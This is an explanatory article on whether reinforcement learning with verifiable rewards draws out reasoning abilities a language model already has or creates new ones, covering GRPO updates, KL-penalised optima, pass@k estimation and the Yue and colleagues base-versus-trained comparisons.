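# Does reinforcement learning on reasoning bring out abilities a language model already has, or create new ones?

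## Reinforcement learning on reasoning, and what "already there" can mean

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program marks them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Models trained this way solve far more problems on the first try than the models they started from, but researchers disagree about why. Some hold that RLVR raises the odds of solutions the starting model could already produce, while others hold that it teaches the model to solve problems it could not solve before.

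The answer matters for research spending because, if RLVR can't create new abilities, money for longer runs would be better spent on building better starting models. It also matters for safety, because reward training may shape a model's goals as well as its abilities. If a small amount of training brings out most of the ability, developers could perhaps get it with less effect on the model's goals.

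### How the training works

Pretraining comes first. A developer takes an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) well from the tokens before it. For DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point of one of the best-known RLVR runs, that body of text came to 14.8 trillion tokens. The product is a base model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token of any text. To get an answer out of it, a program draws tokens from those probabilities one at a time, so two answers to the same question usually differ. The whole dispute turns on this. A base model has no single answer to a problem that one could look up and mark; it has a spread of possible answers, some right, many wrong, and some that are hardly answers at all. (Researchers also use "base model" for whatever model a given reinforcement learning run starts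 from, even where that model has already had some further training.)

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. It helps because each new token is computed from all the tokens before it, so later steps can use intermediate results that the model has already written. Before RLVR, users could get a model to write a chain of thought with a prompt as simple as "Let's think step by step".

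RLVR trains a model on chains of thought that the model itself produces. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this for a model named R1-Zero. Each training step put 32 questions into a template that asked for the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. The model then wrote 16 complete answers, called rollouts, to each question. A checker compared the final result with the known one or, for programming problems, ran the code against test cases. Correct results and correct use of the tags earned rewards with equal weight. An algorithm called GRPO then scored each rollout against the others for the same question and adjusted the model's parameters to make the better ones more probable and the worse ones less. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts, and put the cost at $202,000 in rented chips.

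R1-Zero trained without example solutions during this run. The checker scored only the final answer, so a correct answer earned the same reward whether the reasoning in the rollout was muddled or sound.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the aim of RLVR as a quantity to maximise:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\,[r]$$

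Here $x$ is a problem from the training set $D$, $y$ is an answer sampled from the model $\pi$ with parameters $\theta$, and $r$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Because $r$ is either 0 or 1, the inner average is the probability that one sampled answer is correct. RLVR therefore pushes up the success rate of a single attempt, averaged over problems. The formula does not reward a model for keeping a rare way of solving a problem it hardly ever solves.

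In supervised fine-tuning, the older method, the developer collects problems with good answers from outside the model and trains it to predict those answers token by token, much as in pretraining. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes both methods with one equation, in which they differ only in where the text comes from and how much weight each token gets. Supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed collection of text and gives every token a weight of 1. Reinforcement learning uses text generated by the current model, with weights that depend on the reward. Under GRPO, a poor answer gets a negative weight, which makes it less likely.

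Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on reasoning that a stronger model wrote. It can show a model solutions that the model would hardly ever have written itself, and on small models it often works better than reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* directly compares the two methods on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for high-school students. After fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples instead, it scored 72.6%. About 600,000 of those were reasoning samples from an intermediate version of R1, the successor to R1-Zero. The gap in scores is one reason sceptics treat distillation as the clear case of a model gaining something new and ask whether RLVR ever does the same.

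### One attempt and many attempts

Most published scores are pass@1, the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. Evaluators estimate it by sampling several answers per problem and averaging the results (DeepSeek's AIME figures use 64 per problem). Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A high pass@k doesn't help a user who can't tell which answer is correct, but Yue and colleagues use it to test whether a model can produce a solution at all. Majority voting, often written maj@k, also samples k answers but submits only the most common one.

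These numbers can differ a good deal for the same model. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME at pass@1, 86.7% with majority voting and 90.0% at pass@64.

Pass@1 and pass@k for large k can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves each of two test problems in 1% of attempts, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%. But given a thousand attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only the first. Whether real training does this is an empirical question, but the example shows that a large gain in pass@1 doesn't settle whether training created new abilities.

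### Two early readings

Both positions in the debate go back to work from the same company. In February 2024 Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, raising its accuracy from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on the easier GSM8K. When they sampled repeatedly from the model before and after training, they found that training had raised majority-vote accuracy but not pass@k. They concluded that the gain seemed to come from "boosting the correct response from TopK rather than the enhancement of fundamental capabilities", meaning that training made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce.

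That result came from one model on two tests, and the training was not quite what RLVR means now. The model had already had supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, and the reward came from a second neural network trained to score answers, whereas R1-Zero later used a fixed rule. Shao and colleagues did not claim that the result would hold generally. They suggested that only the majority vote may have improved because they reused the questions from the fine-tuning stage and sampled answers in the simplest way.

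Eleven months later DeepSeek published R1, with a very different emphasis. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. Its pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer, and a list of reflective words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek printed one passage in which the model interrupts its algebra to write about an "aha moment", and described the changes as self-evolution, meaning that the strategies emerged from training with the incentives the developers supplied. *Nature* published the work that September, and the press took up this account. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in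 Landmark Paper* (2025), the company says the model learnt its own reasoning-like strategies, such as checking its work, through rewards for correct answers.

The numbers are impressive, but they fit either reading. A model that starts at 15.6% already solves some of these problems some of the time. The timing of the reflective words is also weaker evidence than it looks, because DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200 and credits that change with a jump in both length and accuracy. Some of the sharp late increase in the use of "wait" may be due to the higher limit.

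In the current version of its paper, DeepSeek gives the base model much of the credit. It says the pretraining text contained a lot of worked reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and that this enabled the base model to generate plausible candidates for reinforcement learning to select from. It also reports that early attempts with smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful gains on the AIME. But DeepSeek also ran the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, and so could not have had transcripts from such models in its pretraining text. The trained model scored 22.3% on the AIME, against 7.9% for the version of Qwen2-Math-7B with ordinary instruction training. Copied transcripts from reasoning models are therefore probably not the whole explanation, though ordinary human mathematics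 in the pretraining text still could be.

### Three meanings of "already there"

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase itself, which covers at least three different claims about a base model.

The claim that an ability is "already there" usually means that the base model gives a correct solution within a stated number of attempts, k. The number has to be stated because, as Yue and colleagues point out, even tokens drawn at random would eventually produce a correct solution if k were astronomically large, and every ability would then be present in everything. They found correct answers at k of 128 or 1,024, which is practical for a laboratory. For the hardest AIME questions, they searched 2,048 samples from a base model and picked out correct chains of thought, many of them long and containing the same kind of reflection that DeepSeek had credited to the training.

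A different claim is that the ability appears under training that carries no information about the task. Half of R1-Zero's reward was of this kind, since the points for using the tags depend on layout and not on mathematics. A model might solve a problem correctly every time but leave the result in running text, where the checker does not look. All of a hundred samples would score zero, so the ability would be missing by the sampling test, but a little training on layout alone would make it appear. Real base models show a milder form of this. Yue and colleagues observed that without worked examples in the prompt, these models often gave unformatted or nonsensical responses, although correctly formatted solutions did appear with enough sampling.

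The mismatch can also go the other way. If one answer in 2,048 is right, the ability passes the sampling test, but a reward that ignores correctness doesn't distinguish that answer from the other 2,047. Training with such a reward could help only if the right answers happened to share a feature, such as length or style, that the training strengthened for reasons unrelated to correctness. Training with a random reward is the strictest version of this test, because the reward doesn't carry information even about an answer's layout.

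The third claim is that the base model has the component skills but never puts them together. *Select and Improve* (2026) gives an example. The problems were chains of small calculations in a finite field (arithmetic on a finite set of numbers), where each result feeds into the next. The model could do the single calculations. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts improved it substantially if its fine-tuning data had included some two-part chains, but not at all if the data had included no chains. In the second case, the model seems to have produced too few correct chains for the reward to have an effect.

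Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, got the opposite result. They first taught a model a set of string transformations, $f$, $g$ and so on, and then used reinforcement learning on compositions such as $g(f(x))$. The model learned compositions it had not seen, including compositions of more than two functions. Next-token training on the same data did not have this effect. *Select and Improve* notes the conflict between the results but doesn't resolve it. One possible reason for the difference is the length of the chain. A model that knows both functions may get a two-step composition right by luck often enough to earn some reward, but it would get five steps in a row right much less often.

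*OMEGA* (2025) tested a different question, though it is sometimes read as further evidence on the same one. It used reinforcement learning to train models on two mathematical skills separately, leaving out every problem that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on the single skills but almost always failed to generalise to the combination. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that practice on separate skills may not be enough for composed tasks, while practice on composed tasks transfers to the separate skills. Neither result contradicts Yuan and colleagues, who did reward composition.

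Yuan and colleagues count learning to combine $f$ and $g$ as acquiring a new skill. Someone who looks only at the component skills could say that the model already had them all. No experiment will settle this disagreement, because both sides agree on what the model did. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes a more useful distinction, in which elicitation makes behaviour that the model can already reach more likely, and creation enlarges the set of behaviours it can reach. The training method doesn't determine which one occurs, since fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations can create abilities, and reinforcement learning that stays close to the base model may only elicit them. But measuring what a model "can reach" requires a test and a sampling budget. A skill that appears in none of 1,000 samples before training and in half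 of them afterwards counts as created at that budget, but it may count as elicited at a budget of a million.

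## How the training update moves probability among a model's own answers

Rewards apply only to answers the model writes, so how far training can move the model from its starting point depends on how each update uses those answers.

### One step of GRPO

GRPO compares the rollouts for one problem, commonly a group of 8 or 16, by turning each 0-or-1 reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

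Suppose one rollout in a group of eight is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.331$. The correct rollout gets an advantage of $0.875/0.331 \approx +2.65$, and each wrong one gets $-0.125/0.331 \approx -0.38$. If seven of the eight are correct instead, each correct rollout gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that for a success rate $p$, the advantage is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a correct answer and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one. GRPO therefore gives the larger advantage, in absolute value, to the rarer outcome in the group, such as a success on a hard problem or a failure on an easy one.

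Every token in a rollout carries that rollout's advantage, so the update also makes any sound steps in a wrong answer less likely.

Developers often take several updates from the same batch of rollouts, and clipping keeps those updates from moving the model too far. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the rollout. The update maximises

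$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" holds $\rho$ between the two limits. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token in a correct rollout earns nothing more once its probability has grown by 20%, and a token in a wrong rollout gets no further push down once its probability has fallen by 20%. That leaves a token at 0.5 room to reach 0.6, but a token at 0.001 only room to reach 0.0012, an asymmetry that comes up again as a possible explanation of gains from random rewards.

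### When every rollout fails

If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward gives no signal on that problem. For a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight contains a correct answer with probability $1 - 0.999^8$, or about 0.8%. If the success rate doesn't change, a run that visits the problem 20 times has about a 15% chance of producing at least one correct answer.

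GRPO doesn't make up for this rarity when a success occurs. In Mroueh's formula, which uses the true success rate, a correct answer to a problem the model solves 1 time in 1,000 would have an advantage of about 32. If it is the only correct answer in a group of eight, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65, the same as if the success rate were 1 in 8, because GRPO estimates the rate from those eight answers alone.

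Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, sampled Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that had only been pretrained, 64 times on each of 2,000 competition problems. It never solved 147 of them. They then trained it on all 2,000 with ordinary GRPO for 1,200 steps. On the 147 problems, pass@8 rose from about 2% to about 24% in the first 300 to 400 steps and then levelled off. At the end, more than three-quarters of the 147 were still unsolved. Zhu and Han conclude that standard training wastes most such problems, and they restore the training signal by showing the model parts of a stronger model's solutions. The rise to 24% also needs explaining, since the model earned almost no reward on these problems at the start.

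### The best distribution under a KL penalty

Sampling is a practical limit. The theoretical case for sharpening sets it aside and asks which distribution over answers would be best if training could find it. Many recipes subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, so for one problem they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

The first term is the success rate. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y))$ over the trained model's answers, and $\beta$ sets how much it costs. To find the maximum, define

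$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y)) + \beta\log Z$. With this in place of $r(y)$, the whole objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$.

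The optimum is thus the base distribution, reweighted. Every correct answer gains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ over every wrong one, and a base success rate $p$ becomes

$$q = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 0.2$ the factor is $e^5$, or about 148, which gives these success rates:

| Base model | After training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.993 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 0.001 | 0.13 |
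| 0.000001 | 0.00015 |
| 0 | 0 |

A solution the base model finds once in 1,000 attempts now appears about once in eight, but an answer with probability zero stays at zero for any positive $\beta$. Two correct answers keep the same odds relative to each other. On this account, training only changes how often the model gives answers it could already give.

Mroueh shows that, under GRPO without clipping, the optimum after each round is still the base distribution times an exponential of the reward. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the weight on the reward now depends on the current success rate. At a success rate of 0.001 and $\beta = 0.2$, the log-odds of success would rise by more than 150 instead of 5, which takes the success rate to almost exactly 1. Mroueh also proves that, under mild conditions, the success rate settles above the base model's, but the proof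 assumes that the base model's rate is not zero.

The formula only partly supports the sceptical position. Under it, training raises the success rate on every problem with a base rate between 0 and 1, so pass@k would rise at every $k$ and the trained model would never fall behind the base model. The formula rules out new answers only because of the penalty. At $\beta = 0$, which some recent runs use, any distribution that puts all its weight on correct answers is optimal. Such a distribution could keep a single solution and drop the rest, or include one that the base model never gave.

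### Why the formula does not settle the matter

The derivation treats the answers to each problem as a distribution that training can set freely. A real model uses one set of parameters for all problems, so an update on problem A also changes the answers to problem B. For a small step of size $\eta$ that raises success on A, the change on B is approximately

$$\Delta\log p_B \approx \eta\,\nabla\log p_B\cdot\nabla p_A$$

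where $\nabla$ stands for the derivatives with respect to the parameters. Nothing here requires a correct rollout on B. If the two problems call for similar steps, practice on A can make solutions to B more likely, until groups on B start to contain some and the reward can act on them directly.

Zhu and Han's results are consistent with this. They held out 22 problems that Qwen3-1.7B had likewise failed in all 64 attempts. After ordinary GRPO on other problems, average accuracy on the 22 rose from 0.6% to 23.9%, and reward on those problems cannot have caused the rise. The set is small, and some of the gain may come from better-formatted answers, so this is weak evidence of new mathematical ability, but better evidence that accuracy can improve on a problem that provides no training signal itself. Zhu and Han also show that transfer can do harm, since an update that improves success on a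 problem with a hint may either raise or lower success on the same problem without the hint.

Actual runs also depart from the formula, under which two problems with the same base success rate should end up with the same rate after training. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) describes two AIME problems that a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After further reinforcement learning, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

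Training also keeps sampling from the updated model. Suppose a solution has four steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. The full solution succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and fewer than one group of eight attempts in 1,000 contains a correct answer. If practice on shorter problems raises each step to 50%, the solution succeeds in about 6% of attempts and 40% of groups contain a correct answer. The base model's initial accuracy still matters. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses a simplified setting in which training works if the base model picks the right step often enough. If it doesn't, the right step may bring no clear gain in the final reward, and training can get stuck at a poor solution. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) likewise finds that a reward at the end of a long chain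 of steps becomes useful when the training problems stay near the limit of what the model can currently do.

Some developers also reset the reference model to the current one during a run, and the factor of 148 then applies again each time. Three rounds would in theory raise a success rate of one in a million to about 77%, but the rollouts would first have to include a success.

The zero in the table raises a different difficulty, because a language model never assigns it. The softmax function, which turns a model's raw scores $z_i$ into probabilities $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, is always positive, so every finite string of tokens has some chance. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) distinguishes exact support, the outputs with any starting probability at all, from empirical support, the outputs that appear in a finite number of samples. Standard training cannot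 extend the exact support, but for a softmax model the exact support already contains everything, so this limit rules nothing out. (Evaluators often create true zeros themselves, by sampling only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. A solution that needs a token outside that set will never appear, however many samples they draw.)

"Outside the support", like "already there", therefore has a clear meaning only at a stated sampling budget, and with any finite budget, a problem the model can occasionally solve may look unsolvable. A problem with a true success rate of 1% has a 53% chance of showing no success in 64 attempts. Some of the problems that Zhu and Han call unsolvable probably had low but nonzero success rates, which would explain the 2% pass@8 before training.

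### Do most updates go to problems already solved?

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, try to explain why gains in pass@1 often come with losses in pass@k at large $k$. For a problem with success rate $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a small rise in $p$ raises pass@k by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times as much. At $k = 256$ this multiplier is 256 when $p = 0$, but only about $4 \times 10^{-13}$ when $p = 1/8$. Chen and colleagues argue that once a problem has produced one correct rollout in eight, further updates on it can't improve pass@256 and can only concentrate the model on the answers it already favours. They call such updates overtraining and say that most updates in standard RLVR are of this kind.

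In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes. Problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts grew from 16% to 64% of the training weight. Averaged over two harder tests, the last 15 passes raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on groups of rollouts that were all incorrect, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both of their tests.

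The argument's weak point is inferring a true success rate of 1/8 from one success in eight rollouts. A problem with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 also occasionally produces a correct rollout, and its pass@256 is only about 23%, so it still has much room to improve. Groups with no success also come from problems with very different true rates. By Chen and colleagues' own calculation, a problem with a pass@256 of 99% produces no success in 87% of groups of eight. Their updates on all-fail groups, which lower the probability of the sampled wrong answers, also require a reward of −1 for wrong answers and a method that doesn't subtract the group mean. Plain GRPO would not update on these groups. All of the evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and one training set.

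Chen and colleagues' accounting also leaves out transfer, since it counts only each update's effect on the problem being practised. Yet they report gains on problems outside the training set. Of 265 test problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts, the trained model solved 70 at least once after two training passes. These gains must come from updates on other problems. Some may be due to chance, because the untrained model would probably have solved some of the 265 on a second set of 256 attempts. Only three of the 70 had five or more correct answers, the point at which Chen and colleagues consider chance an unlikely explanation. After 20 passes, 38 of the 265 counted as solved, but the model no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

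### Does every gain in pass@1 have a price?

In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) makes the stronger claim that, under stated conditions, a gain in pass@1 must come with a loss in pass@$k$ at large $k$. Liu assumes that a language model has a set of solution strategies that it uses across many problems. It picks strategy $j$ with probability $w_j$, and that strategy solves problem $x$ with a fixed probability $q_{xj}$, so the success rate on $x$ is $p_x = \sum_j w_j q_{xj}$. Training applies the same exponential reweighting as before, but to strategies instead of single answers. It multiplies each $w_j$ by $e^{\tau f_j}$ and rescales, where $f_j$ is the strategy's average success over all problems and $\tau$ grows with training.

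Suppose strategy A always solves eight problems out of ten and strategy B always solves the other two. A base model that uses A 60% of the time has a pass@1 of 56% and a pass@10 of 99.9%. If training raises A's share to 95%, pass@1 rises to 77%, but pass@10 falls to 88% because the model now rarely uses B.

Liu first assumes that each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy solves. The strategies' probabilities must sum to 1, so any change to them, including one that raises pass@1, makes at least one strategy less likely and lowers success on the problems that depend on it. The appendix contradicts the first assumption by assuming that every strategy has some success on every problem, but Liu also gives a version in which the other strategies need only be very poor at those problems. To make the pass@k curves cross, Liu also assumes that the base model's hardest problems depend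 entirely on strategies with below-average success, because a loss on one problem isn't enough.

Both assumptions can fail in ordinary cases. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, as careful checking might be, then moving weight to it doesn't lower success on any problem. Even when each strategy is the best at something, training need not cause losses. In one of Liu's examples, two specialists have a success rate of 1 on their own problems and a third strategy has 0.96 on both, and training can shift weight to the third without lowering success on any problem. If the hard problems have a backup strategy that does well on average, the losses may fall on other problems, and the curves need not cross.

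A more basic limitation is that the $q_{xj}$ never change. In this model, training alters how often a strategy comes up but can't improve the strategy or form a new one. Liu's conclusion that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" follows from that premise, so it can't be evidence about whether real training creates abilities. Liu didn't train a language model and relied on published curves for Qwen2.5-7B. On the Omni-MATH test, the GRPO-trained model scored 14.9 points higher than the base model at $k = 1$ and 0.8 points lower at $k = 256$. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, the curves didn't cross at any $k$ up to 256.

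Liu shows that if each problem had its own parameters and training followed the exact gradient, success would never fall on any problem. Drops in success at large $k$ therefore require shared parameters or the noise of small groups. Shared parameters also let practice on one problem help with another.

Chen and colleagues partly test whether raising pass@1 must lower pass@$k$ at large $k$. Their training method gives more weight to problems with few successes and skips those with at least four correct rollouts in eight. It raised pass@1 on all four of their tests without falling below the base model at any measured $k$ up to 256. Its pass@1 was lower than GRPO's (75.6% against 77.5% on MATH-500), so there was still a trade-off between the two methods. These results are consistent with Liu's theorem if the curves cross above 256, or if this model's strategies don't specialise as the theorem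 assumes. Ruling out the second possibility would require identifying the strategies in a real model and measuring which problems depend on each.

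## Comparing base and trained models over many attempts

To measure whether training makes a model lose solutions or find new ones, researchers can sample many answers to each problem from the base model and the trained model, then compare pass@k as $k$ grows.

### Estimating pass@k

Drawing exactly $k$ answers per problem gives a noisy figure, because one lucky answer can decide whether a problem counts as solved. Evaluators therefore draw a larger number, $n$, and count the correct answers, $c$. For each problem they compute

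$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and then average over problems. The denominator is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ answers, and the numerator is the number of those choices that contain no correct answer. The estimate is thus the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that include at least one success. With 2 correct answers in 1,024, pass@128 comes to 23.4%.

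The formula is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the sampling equals the true value. A simpler estimate, which substitutes the observed success rate for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$, gives 22.1% here and is too low on average.

When $k$ equals $n$, there is only one set of answers to choose, so the estimate for each problem is 1 if any answer was correct and 0 if none was. Yue and colleagues set $n$ to the largest $k$ on each of their curves. The estimate is therefore noisiest at the right-hand end of each curve, where they find the base model ahead.

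These comparisons use a large $k$ because a few attempts can't distinguish a problem that a model solves once in 500 tries from one it never solves. With eight attempts, the model will nearly always score zero on both. Yue and colleagues argue that if training added new abilities, it would increase the number of problems the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

But pass@k at large $k$ also depends on how varied a model's answers are. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time gains little from 255 more attempts, even if it reasons well.

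### How the curves can cross

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easier one in 10% of attempts and the harder one in 2%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Pass@k is then $1 - (0.9^k + 0.98^k)/2$ for the base model and $(1 - 0.1^k)/2$ for the trained model.

| Attempts ($k$) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 45.0% |
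| 8 | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| 13 | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| 14 | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| 128 | 96.2% | 50.0% |

The trained model leads by 39 points on a single attempt and falls behind from $k = 14$, because it can never pass 50%.

Training can produce a crossover by lowering the success rate on a problem without removing the ability to solve it. If training had cut the rate on the harder problem to 0.1% instead of zero, the curves would still cross at $k = 14$, and the trained model would score only 56% at 128 attempts. With enough attempts, it would solve both problems.

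A crossover doesn't rule out new abilities either. Pass@k is an average over problems, so if training made one new problem solvable and two old ones unsolvable, the base model would still score higher at large $k$. To check for new abilities, we have to compare which problems each model solves.

### What Yue and colleagues tested

Yue and colleagues made the best-known comparison of this kind, and NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, named their paper a Best Paper Runner-up in 2025.

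The mathematics experiments mostly used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, plus Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. The trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public project that had run GRPO on the GSM8K and MATH training problems with a reward based only on correctness. The experiments also included Oat-Zero-7B, a model from another group with a strong AIME score. The six mathematics tests ranged from GSM8K's school-level problems to the 2024 AIME, and included Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions.

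For code, they compared an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with a version that the Code-R1 project had trained with GRPO. The benchmarks were LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where a program counts as correct only if it passes every unit test. For visual reasoning, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems and tested it on MathVista and MathVision, after removing the multiple-choice questions.

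Yue and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and let them write up to 16,384 tokens. They sampled from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, at a temperature of 0.6. Temperature divides the model's raw scores before the softmax, so a value below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. They chose 0.6 because the base model's text became less coherent above 1.0, while the trained model's performance hardly changed with temperature. They drew 128 answers per problem on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva, and 1,024 on the AIME and the easier AMC.

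The trained models all led with one attempt per problem ($k = 1$), but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at $k = 128$. Oat-Zero-7B began nearly 30 points above its base model on the AIME, but the base model still overtook it with more attempts. The code and visual tests followed the same pattern. Researchers checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found at least one sound chain of thought for most of them, so lucky guesses are not the whole explanation.

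Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained model fell behind because its answers were less varied. They raised its temperature until its token choices were, on average, as spread out as the base model's, which took a temperature of 0.9 on the AMC. The trained model did slightly better at large $k$ than it had at 0.6 but stayed below the base model, so they conclude that lost randomness explains only part of the gap. This control is rough because a higher temperature varies individual tokens, and a model can word the same failing approach in many ways without trying another.

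### Which problems each model solves

On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In a block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model 20, with 19 in common. Training thus appears to have left the model unable to solve four problems in each set that it could solve before, and able to solve one new problem, in LiveCodeBench.

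This is better evidence for sharpening than the curves, since it largely rules out the possibility that larger losses masked new abilities, but there isn't much of it. A problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts may count as solved or unsolved by chance, so re-tests are needed to establish how many of these losses would recur.

The histogram of success rates on Minerva is consistent with the same explanation. After training, more problems had success rates near 100% and fewer had low rates such as 10% or 20%, but more also had a rate of exactly zero. Most of the rise in average accuracy came from problems the base model already solved some of the time.

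Whether a base model seems able to solve a problem can depend on how many attempts it gets. AceReason-Nemotron's developers reported that their model, trained by reinforcement learning, solved four AIME problems that its base model, the already distilled DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had failed in 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues kept sampling from the base model, which solved three of the four within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120. They published a correct chain of thought for each.

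If the base model's true success rate on that last problem was about 1 in 5,120, it had only a 1.2% chance of solving it in 64 attempts. Training would therefore count as creating the ability if the test allowed 64 attempts, but as eliciting it if the test allowed 5,120. Yue and colleagues are right that the base model could already produce the solution, but using it would have taken 5,120 attempts and a way to recognise the right one. A symmetrical test would also give trained models 5,120 attempts at the problems they seem to have lost the ability to solve.

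### The perplexity test

Solving the same problems doesn't mean solving them in the same way, so Yue and colleagues also examined the text of the answers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text. For an answer of $T$ tokens, let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gives to token number $t$, given the problem and the tokens before it. The perplexity is then

$$\text{PPL} = (p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T)^{-1/T}$$

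A perplexity of 2 means that the model assigned the actual next token a geometric mean probability of one half. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Yue and colleagues picked two AIME problems at random and took 16 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from its trained version. They computed the perplexity of the answers under the base model. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range covered by the base model's own answers, which means the base model already assigned a relatively high probability to that kind of text. The researchers conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths were already in the base model's distribution.

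Two problems are very few to support a claim about all reasoning paths. New reasoning is also most likely to appear on problems that only the trained model solves, and the test these two came from had no such problems for this model.

Another weakness of perplexity is that it averages over tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token answer is routine except for one decisive step, which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000. That step raises the answer's perplexity by less than 1%, although the base model would almost never take it. A low perplexity shows that an answer is made of familiar text, but not that the base model would combine the decisive steps within 1,000 attempts. The sampling results are stronger evidence on whether it would.

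### Six algorithms and the sampling efficiency gap

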